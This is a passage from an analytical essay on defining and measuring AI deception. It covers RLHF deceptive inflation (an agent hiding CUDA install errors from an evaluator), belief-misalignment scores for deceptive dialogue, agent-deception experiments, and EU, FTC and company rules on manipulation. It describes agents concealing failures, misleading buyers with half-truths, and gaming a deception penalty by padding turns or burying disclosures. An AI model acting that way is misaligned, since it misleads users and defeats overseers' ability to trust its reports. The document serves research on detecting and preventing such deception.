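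Standard RLHF ignores the difference between G_obs and G, so it trains the system to do work that looks good to the evaluator. The overestimation error of a trace is max(0, G_obs − G), and its underestimation error is max(0, G − G_obs).

Lang and colleagues then define two faults by comparing a policy with a reference policy, usually the one that is truly best:

- A policy shows deceptive inflation if its average overestimation error is higher than the reference policy's and it looks better to the evaluator.
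- It shows overjustification if its average underestimation error is lower than the reference policy's but its true return is lower too.

A PhD student overjustifies if he spends a whole weekly meeting with his supervisor proving how much work he did, leaving no time to discuss what to do next. Lang and colleagues prove that when each state always produces the same observation, any policy that RLHF wrongly ranks above the best one must have at least one of the two faults.

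### An installer that hides its errors

In the main example, an AI agent installs graphics drivers and may then try to install CUDA, a toolkit for running programs on graphics cards. The evaluator sees only a log. The agent can suppress error messages, so a log that doesn't mention CUDA could mean that the agent either never tried to install it or failed and hid the error. Suppose the evaluator thinks these two explanations are equally likely.

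| What the agent does about CUDA | What the log shows | True return | Her estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skips it | nothing | 1 | −2 |
| Tries and fails openly | an error | −4 | −4 |
| Tries, fails and hides the error | nothing | −5 | −2 |
| Succeeds | success | 11 | 11 |

Her estimate for a silent log is 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × (−5) = −2. If half of all attempts succeed, the policies compare as follows:

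| Policy | True average | Average as she sees it |
|---|---|---|
| Skip CUDA | 1 | −2 |
| Try openly | 3.5 | 3.5 |
| Try, hiding any error | 3 | 4.5 |

The best policy attempts the task without hiding errors, but RLHF selects one that hides them. This is deceptive inflation, because the human evaluator overestimates the selected policy's value by 1.5 on average and would not have overestimated an open attempt. If she were more than five-sixths sure that silence meant a hidden failure, RLHF would no longer favor hiding errors.

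Too much suspicion can also lead to overjustification. Suppose only one attempt in ten succeeds and she is 90 per cent sure that a silent log hides a failure. Skipping CUDA is worth 1 and attempting it openly is worth −2.5, so the agent should skip it. But to her, skipping now looks worth −4.4, while an open attempt looks worth its true −2.5. The agent therefore makes an attempt that will probably fail, just to show her that it isn't hiding anything.

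In the first case, the evaluator is evenly undecided about the silent log, so she has no false belief in the ordinary sense. The definition measures her error about the value of the work, so a false belief that makes no difference to that value doesn't count. The error also depends on her not knowing the agent's policy. If she knew it always tried and always hid failures, she would read every silent log as a failure. Lang and colleagues show that the gap between G_obs and G disappears for an evaluator who knows the policy and reasons perfectly, but they consider such an evaluator unrealistic.

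### When feedback reveals the true return

A trainer who knew the evaluator's belief function could allow for it. Her choices depend only on averages under her beliefs, so they cannot distinguish two return functions whose difference averages to zero whatever she observes. Lang and colleagues call the set of such differences the ambiguity:

ambiguity = ker B ∩ im Γ

Here im Γ contains every return function that can come from assigning rewards to states, and ker B contains every function whose average under her beliefs is zero for each observation. If zero is the only function in both, her feedback determines the true return up to a constant.

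In the CUDA example, the feedback from the person judging the agent doesn't determine how much she values each outcome. A successful installation produces the same log whether or not the agent suppressed errors. Suppose she thinks the two cases are equally likely and values both at 11. Values of 1 for a success without suppression and 21 for a success with it have the same average, so they would lead to the same feedback. A system that inferred those values would learn to suppress errors, even though the trainer had modelled her beliefs correctly. In a similar example with another software package, her feedback on other traces determines the value of one of the two traces she can't tell apart, and therefore the value of the other.

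Lang and colleagues tried both methods in four small cases with a simulated evaluator. Ordinary RLHF never found the best policy. Training that accounted for the evaluator's beliefs found it in three cases, although they attribute one of these to luck because some ambiguity remained. They also prove that when there is no ambiguity, a small error in the assumed beliefs causes only a small error in the inferred return. It is harder to find out what evaluators believe in the first place. Evaluators differ, and Lang and colleagues acknowledge that people form beliefs about a few features that matter to them, not about complete traces.

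### Deception as regret

A trainer can also use the listener's beliefs directly, as something for the speaker to avoid damaging. Abdulhai, Caroll and colleagues (2024), in *Defining Deception in Decision Making*, measure deception by the listener's regret:

regret = her expected reward if she acts on her earlier beliefs − her expected reward after hearing the speaker

The speaker is deceptive if the listener's regret is positive, neutral if it is zero and "altruistic" if it is negative. The definition does not specify the listener's reward, which can be what she gains from her decision, the accuracy of her beliefs, or a mixture.

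Suppose again that a good car is worth £2,000 to the buyer and a failing one would cost her £8,000. The seller's line about the inspection raises her confidence in the engine from 70 to 92 per cent, so she buys the car instead of leaving. Her resulting regret is £8,000 if the engine is failing and −£2,000 if it is good, in which case the seller counts as altruistic. If a failing engine would instead cost her £30,000, she leaves whether or not she hears the line. When the engine is failing, her regret about that decision is zero, but a measure based on accuracy would register that the probability she gives to the truth has fallen from 30 to 8 per cent.

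A measure based only on the listener's decision would also allow a lie that leads her to a better choice. Someone who objects to deception because it harms people could accept that, but Korsgaard's Kantian would say that the liar had still made the decision for her.

To compare these measures with people's intuitions, the researchers asked 50 people to rate how deceptive a speaker was in conversations about a house sale, nutrition and small talk between colleagues, 1,500 in all. These are the correlations with their ratings:

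| Conversation | Regret about the decision | Regret about beliefs | Both combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| House sale | 0.34 | 0.67 | 0.70 |
| Nutrition | 0.17 | 0.25 | 0.37 |
| Small talk | 0.26 | 0.37 | 0.48 |

The belief measure did better than the decision measure in all three, which supports writing the rule about beliefs. The combined measure has an unfair advantage because the researchers used regression to fit it to human ratings. Even so, it explains little of how people judged the nutrition conversations.

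### Belief misalignment

Abdulhai, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating & Reducing Deceptive Dialogue From Language Models with Multi-turn RL*, apply the idea to whole conversations. They describe the world as a short list of true-or-false features and count how many the listener has wrong:

belief misalignment = (errors at the end − errors at the start) / number of speaker's turns

For example, a house might be big and quiet and have a backyard, but no garage or basement. A buyer who initially believes it has all five features is wrong about two. A seller who corrects both false beliefs by answering her questions honestly gets a negative score. A score that measured only how much her beliefs changed would make this honest seller look deceptive.

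The score can also detect deception that involves no lie. In one sample conversation, a customer asks a support agent whether a laptop has a touchscreen. It doesn't, but the agent responds by praising its "vibrant, responsive panel". The customer ends up wrong about the touchscreen, the weight and the battery. A judge model that looked for deceptive statements found none, but belief misalignment was 0.6.

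Abdulhai and colleagues generated more than 24,000 conversations in four tasks. A seller invites a buyer to view a house, a nutritionist advises a patient, a charity worker asks for a donation of up to $2, and two agents divide books, hats and balls. Eight models from 2024 or earlier, including GPT-4o mini and several versions of Llama 3.1, played the speaker, and another model played an unsuspecting listener. A separate model then read the conversation and the listener's private instructions and estimated what the listener believed.

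Twenty people rated 60 of the conversations for deceptiveness. Belief misalignment correlated with their ratings at 0.79, compared with 0.74 for the size of the belief change and 0.58 to 0.67 for scores based on individual statements. With so few conversations, the difference between 0.79 and 0.74 may be due to chance. The raters were judging the speaker, so the correlation doesn't show that the estimates of the listener's beliefs were right.

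Training a model to follow instructions did not reliably make it less misleading. This training lowered the smaller Llama model's score from 0.44 to 0.13 in the nutrition task but raised the larger model's score from 0.20 to 0.67 in the house task.

### Training a seller

The researchers then used belief misalignment as a training signal, but only in the house task. They trained the smaller Llama model on about 9,700 conversations and tested it on 2,400 others.

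| Seller | Task reward | Belief misalignment |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, before training | 0.52 | 0.42 |
| Same model, instruction-tuned | 0.53 | 0.49 |
| Llama 3.1 70B, instruction-tuned and told to be honest | 0.45 | 0.75 |
| 8B model trained to imitate filtered conversations | 0.52 | 0.25 |
| 8B model trained by reinforcement learning | 0.40 | 0.11 |

Telling a model to be honest didn't work in this case, since the larger model scored 0.68 without that instruction. Reinforcement learning lowered misalignment the most. Task reward fell by about a quarter compared with the instruction-tuned model, though Abdulhai and colleagues say the method didn't significantly sacrifice performance. Imitating filtered conversations achieved more than half of the improvement with almost no loss of reward.

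The paper describes the fall from 0.49 to 0.11 as a 77.6 per cent reduction in deception, but that percentage depends on where the scale puts zero. Raw scores in the house task ran from about −1, for conversations that corrected the buyer's beliefs, to 0.5, and the paper rescales them to between 0 and 1. If the rescaling was linear over that range, a conversation that left the buyer no better or worse informed would score about 0.67. Both models would then have left buyers better informed on average, and the trained one much better, which would still be a good result but different from removing three-quarters of the deception.

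### How good are the estimates?

Some of the paper's examples suggest that the estimating model makes basic mistakes. In one, a charity worker talks at length about a planned community kitchen, yet by the last reading the donor supposedly no longer believes the charity is planning one. According to the paper, the worker is at fault for letting the donor think the charity has already helped 100 children. But the donor already believed this in the first reading, so this belief did not raise the score.

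In another example, a patient starts out with correct beliefs about all five ways of boosting energy. After the nutritionist talks about protein, the model's next estimate is that the patient believes only protein works. That estimate exactly matches the patient's stated preferences, so it may reflect what the patient wanted rather than what the patient believed.

The method would also miss the car seller's half-truth. The published readings record each belief as 1 or 0, so a buyer who went from 70 to 92 per cent sure would probably show no change. The features are also independent, so no listener infers one from another. Abdulhai and colleagues discuss a buyer who hears, truthfully, that a house has many bathrooms and wrongly concludes that it has many bedrooms. They deliberately left such cases out because human raters would find them hard to judge. That is understandable in a first experiment,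 but a rule about beliefs is most useful in these cases.

They also acknowledge that the score can be too high when a listener jumps to conclusions and too low when she is stubbornly sceptical. They reply that the listener in their experiments is rational, but a company that deployed a trained chatbot could not say that its customers were rational.

### Measuring decisions and votes instead

Researchers can measure what the listener does instead of estimating its beliefs. In *Inter-Agent Influence*, Smith, Guo and colleagues (2026) told one AI agent to persuade, deceive or coerce another and compared the results with runs in which it had no such instruction. In one task, the agents negotiated a meeting time for their users over at most 12 turns. Instructions to deceive raised the first agent's average outcome by 0.29 on a scale from 0 to 1. Instructions to persuade or coerce raised it little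 overall because more negotiations broke down. Deception also had the largest effect in three tasks where the second agent had to approve or reject a request.

These numbers are easier to trust than estimated beliefs, but a changed decision doesn't show which belief changed. Smith and colleagues therefore also used models to check the first agent's statements against the documents for each scenario. They define deception as introducing false information, and their definition of persuasion allows for framing. The car seller's remark would probably count as persuasion.

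*Deception and Communication in Autonomous Multi-Agent Systems* (Milkowski and Weninger, 2026) analyzed 1,100 games of Among Us, in which a few secret impostors try to eliminate the rest of the crew. In each game, four to eight agents, all running Llama 3.2, held three rounds of discussion and then voted privately on whom to eject. The impostors rarely lied outright. They mostly made vague or hedged statements, and did so more under social pressure, but this wasn't reliably linked to winning. Because the agents voted only after the discussion, the votes don't measure how much it changed anyone's mind. Another private vote before the discussion would provide a baseline.

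### What a penalty would teach

A score that works as a measurement can fail as a reward, because training reinforces whatever lowers it. Belief misalignment is divided by the number of turns, so a seller can look more honest by padding the conversation, even if every estimate is correct. A seller who leaves a buyer wrong about three more features scores 1.5 if he speaks twice and 0.3 if he speaks ten times.

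Errors in the estimates create further loopholes. The estimating model has the transcript and the listener's private instructions, but it must infer what the listener took in, much as Lang and colleagues' evaluator must infer what happened from the log. A chatbot could learn to mention the failing engine in a subordinate clause on the third screen of text, where the model would pick it up but most customers would miss it. *AI Deception* warns that countermeasures can select for subtler deception. In the house experiment, the same score served as both the reward and the test, so the low final score doesn't show whether the seller became honest or learned to exploit the estimating model's errors. Asking human buyers what they believed after talking to the trained seller would be a better test.

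A penalty also allows deception when the reward is high enough, whereas a shield blocks a deceptive policy regardless of its reward. Suppose a sales program gets a reward of 1 for a sale, and the inspection line turns a certain refusal into a certain sale while raising the buyer's false confidence by 0.22. Using the line increases the program's total reward unless the penalty is more than about 4.5 times the rise in confidence. The best result in the house experiment came from a reward based on belief misalignment alone. When the researchers also rewarded task success, using a different training algorithm, misalignment was 0.29. A company that trains a chatbot to sell would likewise be rewarding task success.

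Whether a penalty punishes silence depends on its baseline. A penalty that counted every false belief at the end of the conversation would punish a silent seller for false beliefs the buyer already had. Regret and belief misalignment both measure the change from the buyer's earlier beliefs, so silence that changes nothing scores zero. In training, however, a score below zero acts as a bonus, and a system that could earn it by correcting the buyer has a reason to keep talking. It might lecture her about the basement when she had asked about the garden. A trainer who wanted to forbid deception without creating a duty to inform could set all negative scores to zero.

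Simplification is harder to handle, because almost any explanation leaves the listener wrong about something. A mechanic who tells a novice that the engine is "worn out" may give her a crude and partly false idea of which parts have failed, but she rightly decides not to buy the car. Abdulhai and colleagues (2024) ask whether a speaker is deceptive if the listener's beliefs get slightly worse overall but better on the points that matter to her decision, and they leave the question open. Judging the speaker only by the listener's beliefs about a fixed list of features settles the question, because errors about anything else don't count. The mechanic is then not deceptive if the list leaves out individual parts, but a seller trained on the same list has no reason to avoid misleading her about anything that isn't on it.

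## Prohibitions in law and in company rules for AI

A trainer who penalises an AI system for causing false beliefs has to measure those beliefs numerically. Lawmakers and AI companies usually write their prohibitions in ordinary language instead, and leave regulators, courts or the AI system itself to decide what the words require in each case.

### The manipulation ban in the EU AI Act

Article 5 of the AI Act, the European Union's main law on artificial intelligence, bans a short list of practices. According to the Bundesnetzagentur's *Prohibited practices*, a guide from the German regulator, the original bans have applied since 2 February 2025 and require a case-by-case assessment. Article 5(1)(a) covers manipulation and deception. It has four conditions, and a company breaks it only by meeting all of them:

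1. The company places an AI system on the market, puts it into service or uses it.
2. The system deploys subliminal, "purposefully manipulative" or deceptive techniques.
3. The techniques have "the objective, or the effect" of materially distorting people's behaviour. They do this by appreciably impairing people's ability to make an informed decision, so that they take a decision they would not otherwise have taken.
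4. This causes someone significant harm, or is reasonably likely to.

The Act leaves most of these terms undefined. The European Commission's *EU Commission Guidelines on prohibited AI practices established by the AI Act* (February 2025) explain them at length. The guidelines are not binding, because only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively (European Commission, *Commission publishes the Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence (AI) practices*, 2025).

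This rule applies only to AI systems, so a human car seller can't break it. Suppose instead that the dealer uses a sales chatbot that tells the buyer, "It passed its inspection last month."

The remark is true, but it can still be a deceptive technique, because the Commission counts presenting "false or misleading information" as deceptive when the objective or effect is to deceive people and undermine their free choice. The Commission also reads "subliminal" broadly, to cover influence when people don't notice it, how it works or what it does to them. One of its examples is misdirection, which means drawing attention to one thing so that a person misses another. A chatbot that talked about the upholstery until the buyer forgot the oil under the car could therefore be using a subliminal technique.

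The ban also covers techniques that people are aware of but cannot control or resist, so it could apply to an AI companion that openly uses guilt to stop a user from leaving.

The ban covers "purposefully" manipulative techniques, but the Commission doesn't require any human to intend the manipulation. A system may have learned the techniques from its training data, or because human feedback rewarded them. The guidelines cite work on manipulation by Carroll and colleagues here, and a paper by Ward and others for the similar point that systems can learn to deceive because it improves their performance. Incidental manipulative behaviour falls outside the ban if the provider took appropriate precautions. A chatbot that makes things up by accident also falls outside it in many cases, particularly if the provider has warned users, built in safeguards and kept it out of sensitive areas such as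 health and elections.

### Objective, decision and harm

The objective in the third condition can belong to the chatbot's provider, the dealer or the chatbot itself. The effect alone also meets the condition, so the rule covers a seller who doesn't care what buyers conclude.

It is less clear whether the rule covers failed attempts. The Act refers to techniques "thereby causing" people to take a decision, which seems to require that somebody takes one. The Commission thinks it is enough that the system is likely to have this effect or capable of it. On that reading, a dealer could break the rule by launching the chatbot, before it had misled any customers. A court might prefer the literal reading, since the Commission also recommends interpreting bans that carry the highest fines narrowly.

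In the earlier calculation, the remark about the inspection made the buyer confident enough in the engine to buy the car, so it led her to a decision she would not otherwise have taken. Like the behavioural definition of belief in causal games, this condition excludes false beliefs that don't affect a decision.

"Otherwise" also needs a baseline. Suppose the buyer had already been confident enough to buy the car. She would have bought it if the chatbot had said nothing, but not if it had told her that the engine was failing. The remark therefore changed nothing compared with silence, but compared with an informed choice, it helped to keep her in a mistake that cost her £8,000. The word "causing" favours silence as the baseline, but the reference to an informed decision favours an informed choice. For the Commission, an informed decision requires knowledge of the relevant information, including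 the risks and benefits of each option.

The fourth condition is the hardest to meet. Financial loss counts as harm, along with physical and psychological damage, but the Act doesn't say how large a loss is significant. The Commission looks at how severe the harm is, whether it lasts, its context and cumulative effects, how many people it affects, and how vulnerable they are. An £8,000 loss might qualify if it used up the buyer's savings, but might not if she could return the car within a week. The effect on each individual also has to be significant, so a chatbot that misled a million people into losing £5 each would probably fall outside the ban.

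A company that breaks the ban faces a fine of up to €35 million or 7 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) amended Article 5 in July 2026 but left point (a) unchanged. It added bans on AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or sexual images of identifiable people without their consent. The bans took effect on 2 December, according to the European Commission's *AI Act ban on nudification apps starts applying* (2026). They are much closer to a list of forbidden outputs than point (a) is. An inspector can look at an image and ask for a record of consent without considering what viewers came to believe.

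National authorities enforce Article 5, either on their own initiative or after a complaint. The Commission has separate powers over AI models. Since August 2026 these have included evaluating models and fining their providers up to 3 per cent of turnover or €15 million, according to *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026). In mid-October, *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (Euronews, 2026) described incidents at AI laboratories as the first test of the rules' enforcement. This suggests that no authority had yet brought a prominent case under the manipulation ban, so the ban's meaning still depends on the guidelines rather than on decided cases.

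### The average consumer and the reasonable consumer

Consumer law has dealt with half-truths for much longer. The EU's Unfair Commercial Practices Directive of 2005 applies to traders who deal with consumers, whether or not they use AI. Under Article 6, a practice is misleading if it deceives or is likely to deceive the average consumer, "even if the information is factually correct", and is likely to lead her to make a decision about a purchase that she would not otherwise have made. Article 7 also covers misleading omissions, such as leaving out information the average consumer needs for an informed decision, or hiding it in unclear language. The article would apply to the forty pages of test results that only an expert could interpret.

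The average consumer is reasonably well informed, observant and cautious. The Commission explains that this is a legal standard, not a statistical one, so a court doesn't need to show that some percentage of customers misunderstood. The court judges how a typical person would react, and may use behavioural research to do so. Unlike the logically omniscient agents of epistemic logic, the average consumer doesn't have to be a perfect reasoner. In a 2024 case about the Italian lender Compass Banca, the Court of Justice accepted that cognitive biases may impair the average consumer's decisions.

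The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) set out a similar test in its 1983 policy statement on deception. A representation, omission or practice is deceptive if it is likely to mislead a consumer acting reasonably in the circumstances and is material, meaning likely to affect her choice. The seller's intention doesn't matter. If a claim conveys two meanings to reasonable consumers and one of them is false, the seller is liable for the false one. "It passed its inspection" could reasonably mean that the whole car passed, so the seller can't defend himself by saying it could also refer to the brakes alone.

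Under the FTC's Policy Statement on Deception, a claim can be deceptive even if reasonable consumers understand it in different ways. If only 40 per cent of buyers took a seller's remark to cover the engine, the FTC could still find it deceptive. But sellers aren't responsible for every misunderstanding. The statement repeats an earlier example, in which a few people may believe all Danish pastry comes from Denmark, and a baker isn't responsible for their mistake.

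Both tests answer the question of whose beliefs count by replacing the actual buyer with a reference listener. An official doesn't have to find out what this buyer thought, and a trader can check an advertisement before anyone has seen it. Here is how the three laws would probably treat the dealer's chatbot, assuming that each of them applies and the engine is failing:

| What the chatbot does | AI Act | EU consumer law | FTC statement |
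|---|---|---|---|
| Tells an ordinary buyer that the car passed | Prohibited only if significant harm is likely | Misleading | Deceptive |
| Says the same to a mechanic, who isn't fooled | Probably permitted in his case, since no harm is likely | Misleading if it would be likely to deceive the average customer | Deceptive if it would be likely to mislead a reasonable customer |
| Doesn't mention the engine at all | Unclear, because the ban requires a technique | Misleading, if the average buyer needs to know | Probably deceptive, since offering a car for sale implies that it is fit for use |
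| Keeps a buyer talking until her last bus has gone | Prohibited only if significant harm is likely | Possibly an aggressive practice, which the directive bans separately | Not deceptive, since she believes nothing false |

The tests adjust the reference listener for vulnerable groups. Under the directive, if a trader could foresee that a practice would affect people who are especially vulnerable because of infirmity, age or credulity, a court judges the practice from the perspective of the average member of that group. The FTC does the same for groups that a seller targets. It would judge an advertisement for a cancer cure by its effect on an ordinary terminally ill patient.

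Article 5(1)(b) of the AI Act bans exploiting vulnerabilities due to age, disability or a specific social or economic situation. Unlike point (a), it doesn't require that a person's ability to make an informed decision be impaired, because the Commission thinks such people may already be less able to make one. It still requires significant harm. Being in serious debt can count as a specific economic situation. Loneliness doesn't count as a listed vulnerability, though exploiting it may fall under point (a). Ignorance about cars isn't listed either, so an ordinary car buyer has to rely on point (a) or on consumer law.

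A chatbot that adapts to each customer exposes a weakness in these tests. Suppose most customers know that the inspection covers only the brakes, but the chatbot can tell from the conversation that this buyer doesn't, and it mentions the inspection only to customers like her. The average consumer would not be misled, so a test based on the average consumer could clear the chatbot even though it deceived the people it had picked out. The Commission allows for this by letting authorities judge highly personalised manipulation from the point of view of the specific individual. Authorities would then need evidence about an actual person, which the average-consumer test doesn't require. The chatbot's records of what it inferred about the buyer might provide that evidence.

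### Rules that companies write for their models

The AI company Anthropic trains its Claude models using a document it calls a constitution, which describes how Claude should behave. Under the January 2026 version, Claude should basically never lie to or actively deceive anyone it interacts with, including through white lies and "false impressions intentionally created via technically true statements or selective framings". This definition refers to the listener's beliefs and the speaker's intention, and it clearly covers the half-truth about the inspection.

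Anthropic defines manipulation by the methods used to influence someone. Its model Claude should not use techniques that "exploit psychological weaknesses or otherwise bypass someone's rational agency", and it may appeal to emotions only where the appeal is accurate and relevant. Claude would therefore break the rule if it wore down a tired buyer, even if it invented no facts.

Under the 2025 versions of OpenAI's equivalent document, the Model Spec, the assistant should by default not mislead users, either by making intentionally untrue statements or by "deliberately withholding information that would materially change the user's understanding of the truth". This rule also combines intention with an effect on belief, and the word "materially" limits it much as materiality limits the FTC's test. A separate rule forbids the assistant to steer users in pursuit of its own agenda. The rule's examples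 of steering include concealing relevant facts and psychological manipulation, which it doesn't define.

Both companies' rules are stricter than the AI Act about small deceptions, because they don't require significant harm. They are more lenient in another respect, because they depend on intention. A chatbot that mentioned the inspection to everyone only because the remark was in its sales script might not intend anyone to misunderstand, but EU consumer law would still treat the remark as misleading. Both companies partly fill this gap by asking their models to volunteer relevant information. Anthropic lets other considerations outweigh that duty, including a business customer's legitimate reasons for keeping something private, but a dealer's wish to hide a failing engine would hardly be legitimate.

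The companies' rules also concern the beliefs of the actual person in the conversation, which the model has to predict, rather than those of a reference listener. This suits a system that can ask the buyer what she thinks the inspection covered. It also makes compliance harder to verify, because an auditor has to establish what the model intended and what the user came to believe, and neither document provides a test for intent or belief.

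In *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models* (2025), Zhang and colleagues gave 12 models a large set of scenarios that forced a choice between two values. OpenAI's models violated the company's Model Spec far more often in the scenarios where the 12 models' answers differed most. The language models that judged compliance often disagreed about what the text required. Their disagreement is evidence that the wording leaves room for interpretation, although the scenarios covered the whole document and not just deception.

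### Objections to open standards

Lawyers and researchers criticized the AI Act's vague terms before Parliament had finished work on it. Franklin, Tomei and Gorman's *Strengthening the EU AI Act* (2023) examined a draft whose manipulation ban was almost the same as the final one. They proposed that an informed decision should require comprehension, accurate information, an understanding of the AI's influence, and the absence of manipulation. The last requirement makes the rule circular, because an authority would identify harmful manipulation partly by asking whether a decision was informed, and would have to rule out manipulation to answer that question.

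Franklin and colleagues' definition of deception is clearer than the Act, but its precision excludes some cases. Under their definition, an AI system deceives if it intentionally creates a false or misleading impression about its own goals, capabilities, operations or effects, with the aim of distorting someone's understanding or behaviour in a way likely to cause significant harm. This fits a system that behaves well only while it is being tested. It would cover the car sale only if the chatbot also misrepresented what it knew, because the buyer's mistake is about the engine rather than the chatbot.

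They also objected that the ban covers changes in behaviour but not in preferences. A system could change people's preferences now and affect their behaviour only much later, when nobody would connect the two. The Commission's guidelines partly meet this objection, because they include effects on how people form opinions and beliefs and don't require the harm to follow quickly.

Another objection is that nobody can prove what a person would otherwise have decided. This is often true of a single buyer, whose own account may be unreliable once she has an £8,000 repair bill. It is less of a problem when a chatbot talks to thousands of people, because companies routinely compare versions of a sales pitch and a regulator could ask for the results. Suppose 1,000 randomly chosen customers were told only that a car had passed its inspection, and 300 bought one. Another 1,000 were also told that the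 inspection covered only the brakes, and 180 bought one. The half-truth then produced about 120 extra sales. The results wouldn't show which buyers would otherwise have declined. A customer suing for her own loss would need to prove that she was one of them, but a regulator could show that the half-truth distorted decisions without identifying anyone.

Because of the harm threshold, the ban does not cover the Commission's example of a therapeutic chatbot that uses subliminal techniques to help people stop smoking, since any discomfort is temporary and the benefit to health outweighs it. Yet the stated purpose of the ban is to protect autonomy as well as wellbeing, and Korsgaard's objection to benevolent lies applies here too. The Commission's other example, a language course that openly offers subliminal lessons to people who consent to them, is much easier to defend. The threshold makes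 more sense as a limit on when companies can be fined up to 7 per cent of turnover than as a judgement about which deceptions are wrong. Consumer law has no such threshold, but it applies only when a trader is dealing with a consumer. A chatbot that deceived a user for no commercial reason, without doing serious harm, might break neither law.

The case for open standards is that a drafter can't foresee every way of misleading someone, and a company could design its chatbot to mislead people in ways that a published list doesn't prohibit. In its constitution, Anthropic gives a similar reason for generally preferring judgment to strict rules, but concedes that rules are more predictable and make violations easier to identify. Predictability matters more for a law with large fines, because companies may become overcautious if they can't tell what is allowed.

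The Unfair Commercial Practices Directive combines a list of banned practices with a general test. The practices listed in its annex, such as falsely stating that an offer will last only a very short time, are always unfair, so traders know in advance not to use them and courts don't have to consider the average consumer. All other practices, including half-truths, fall under the general test. The EU could similarly keep the broad ban in Article 5 of the AI Act and add specific manipulative techniques as authorities find them.
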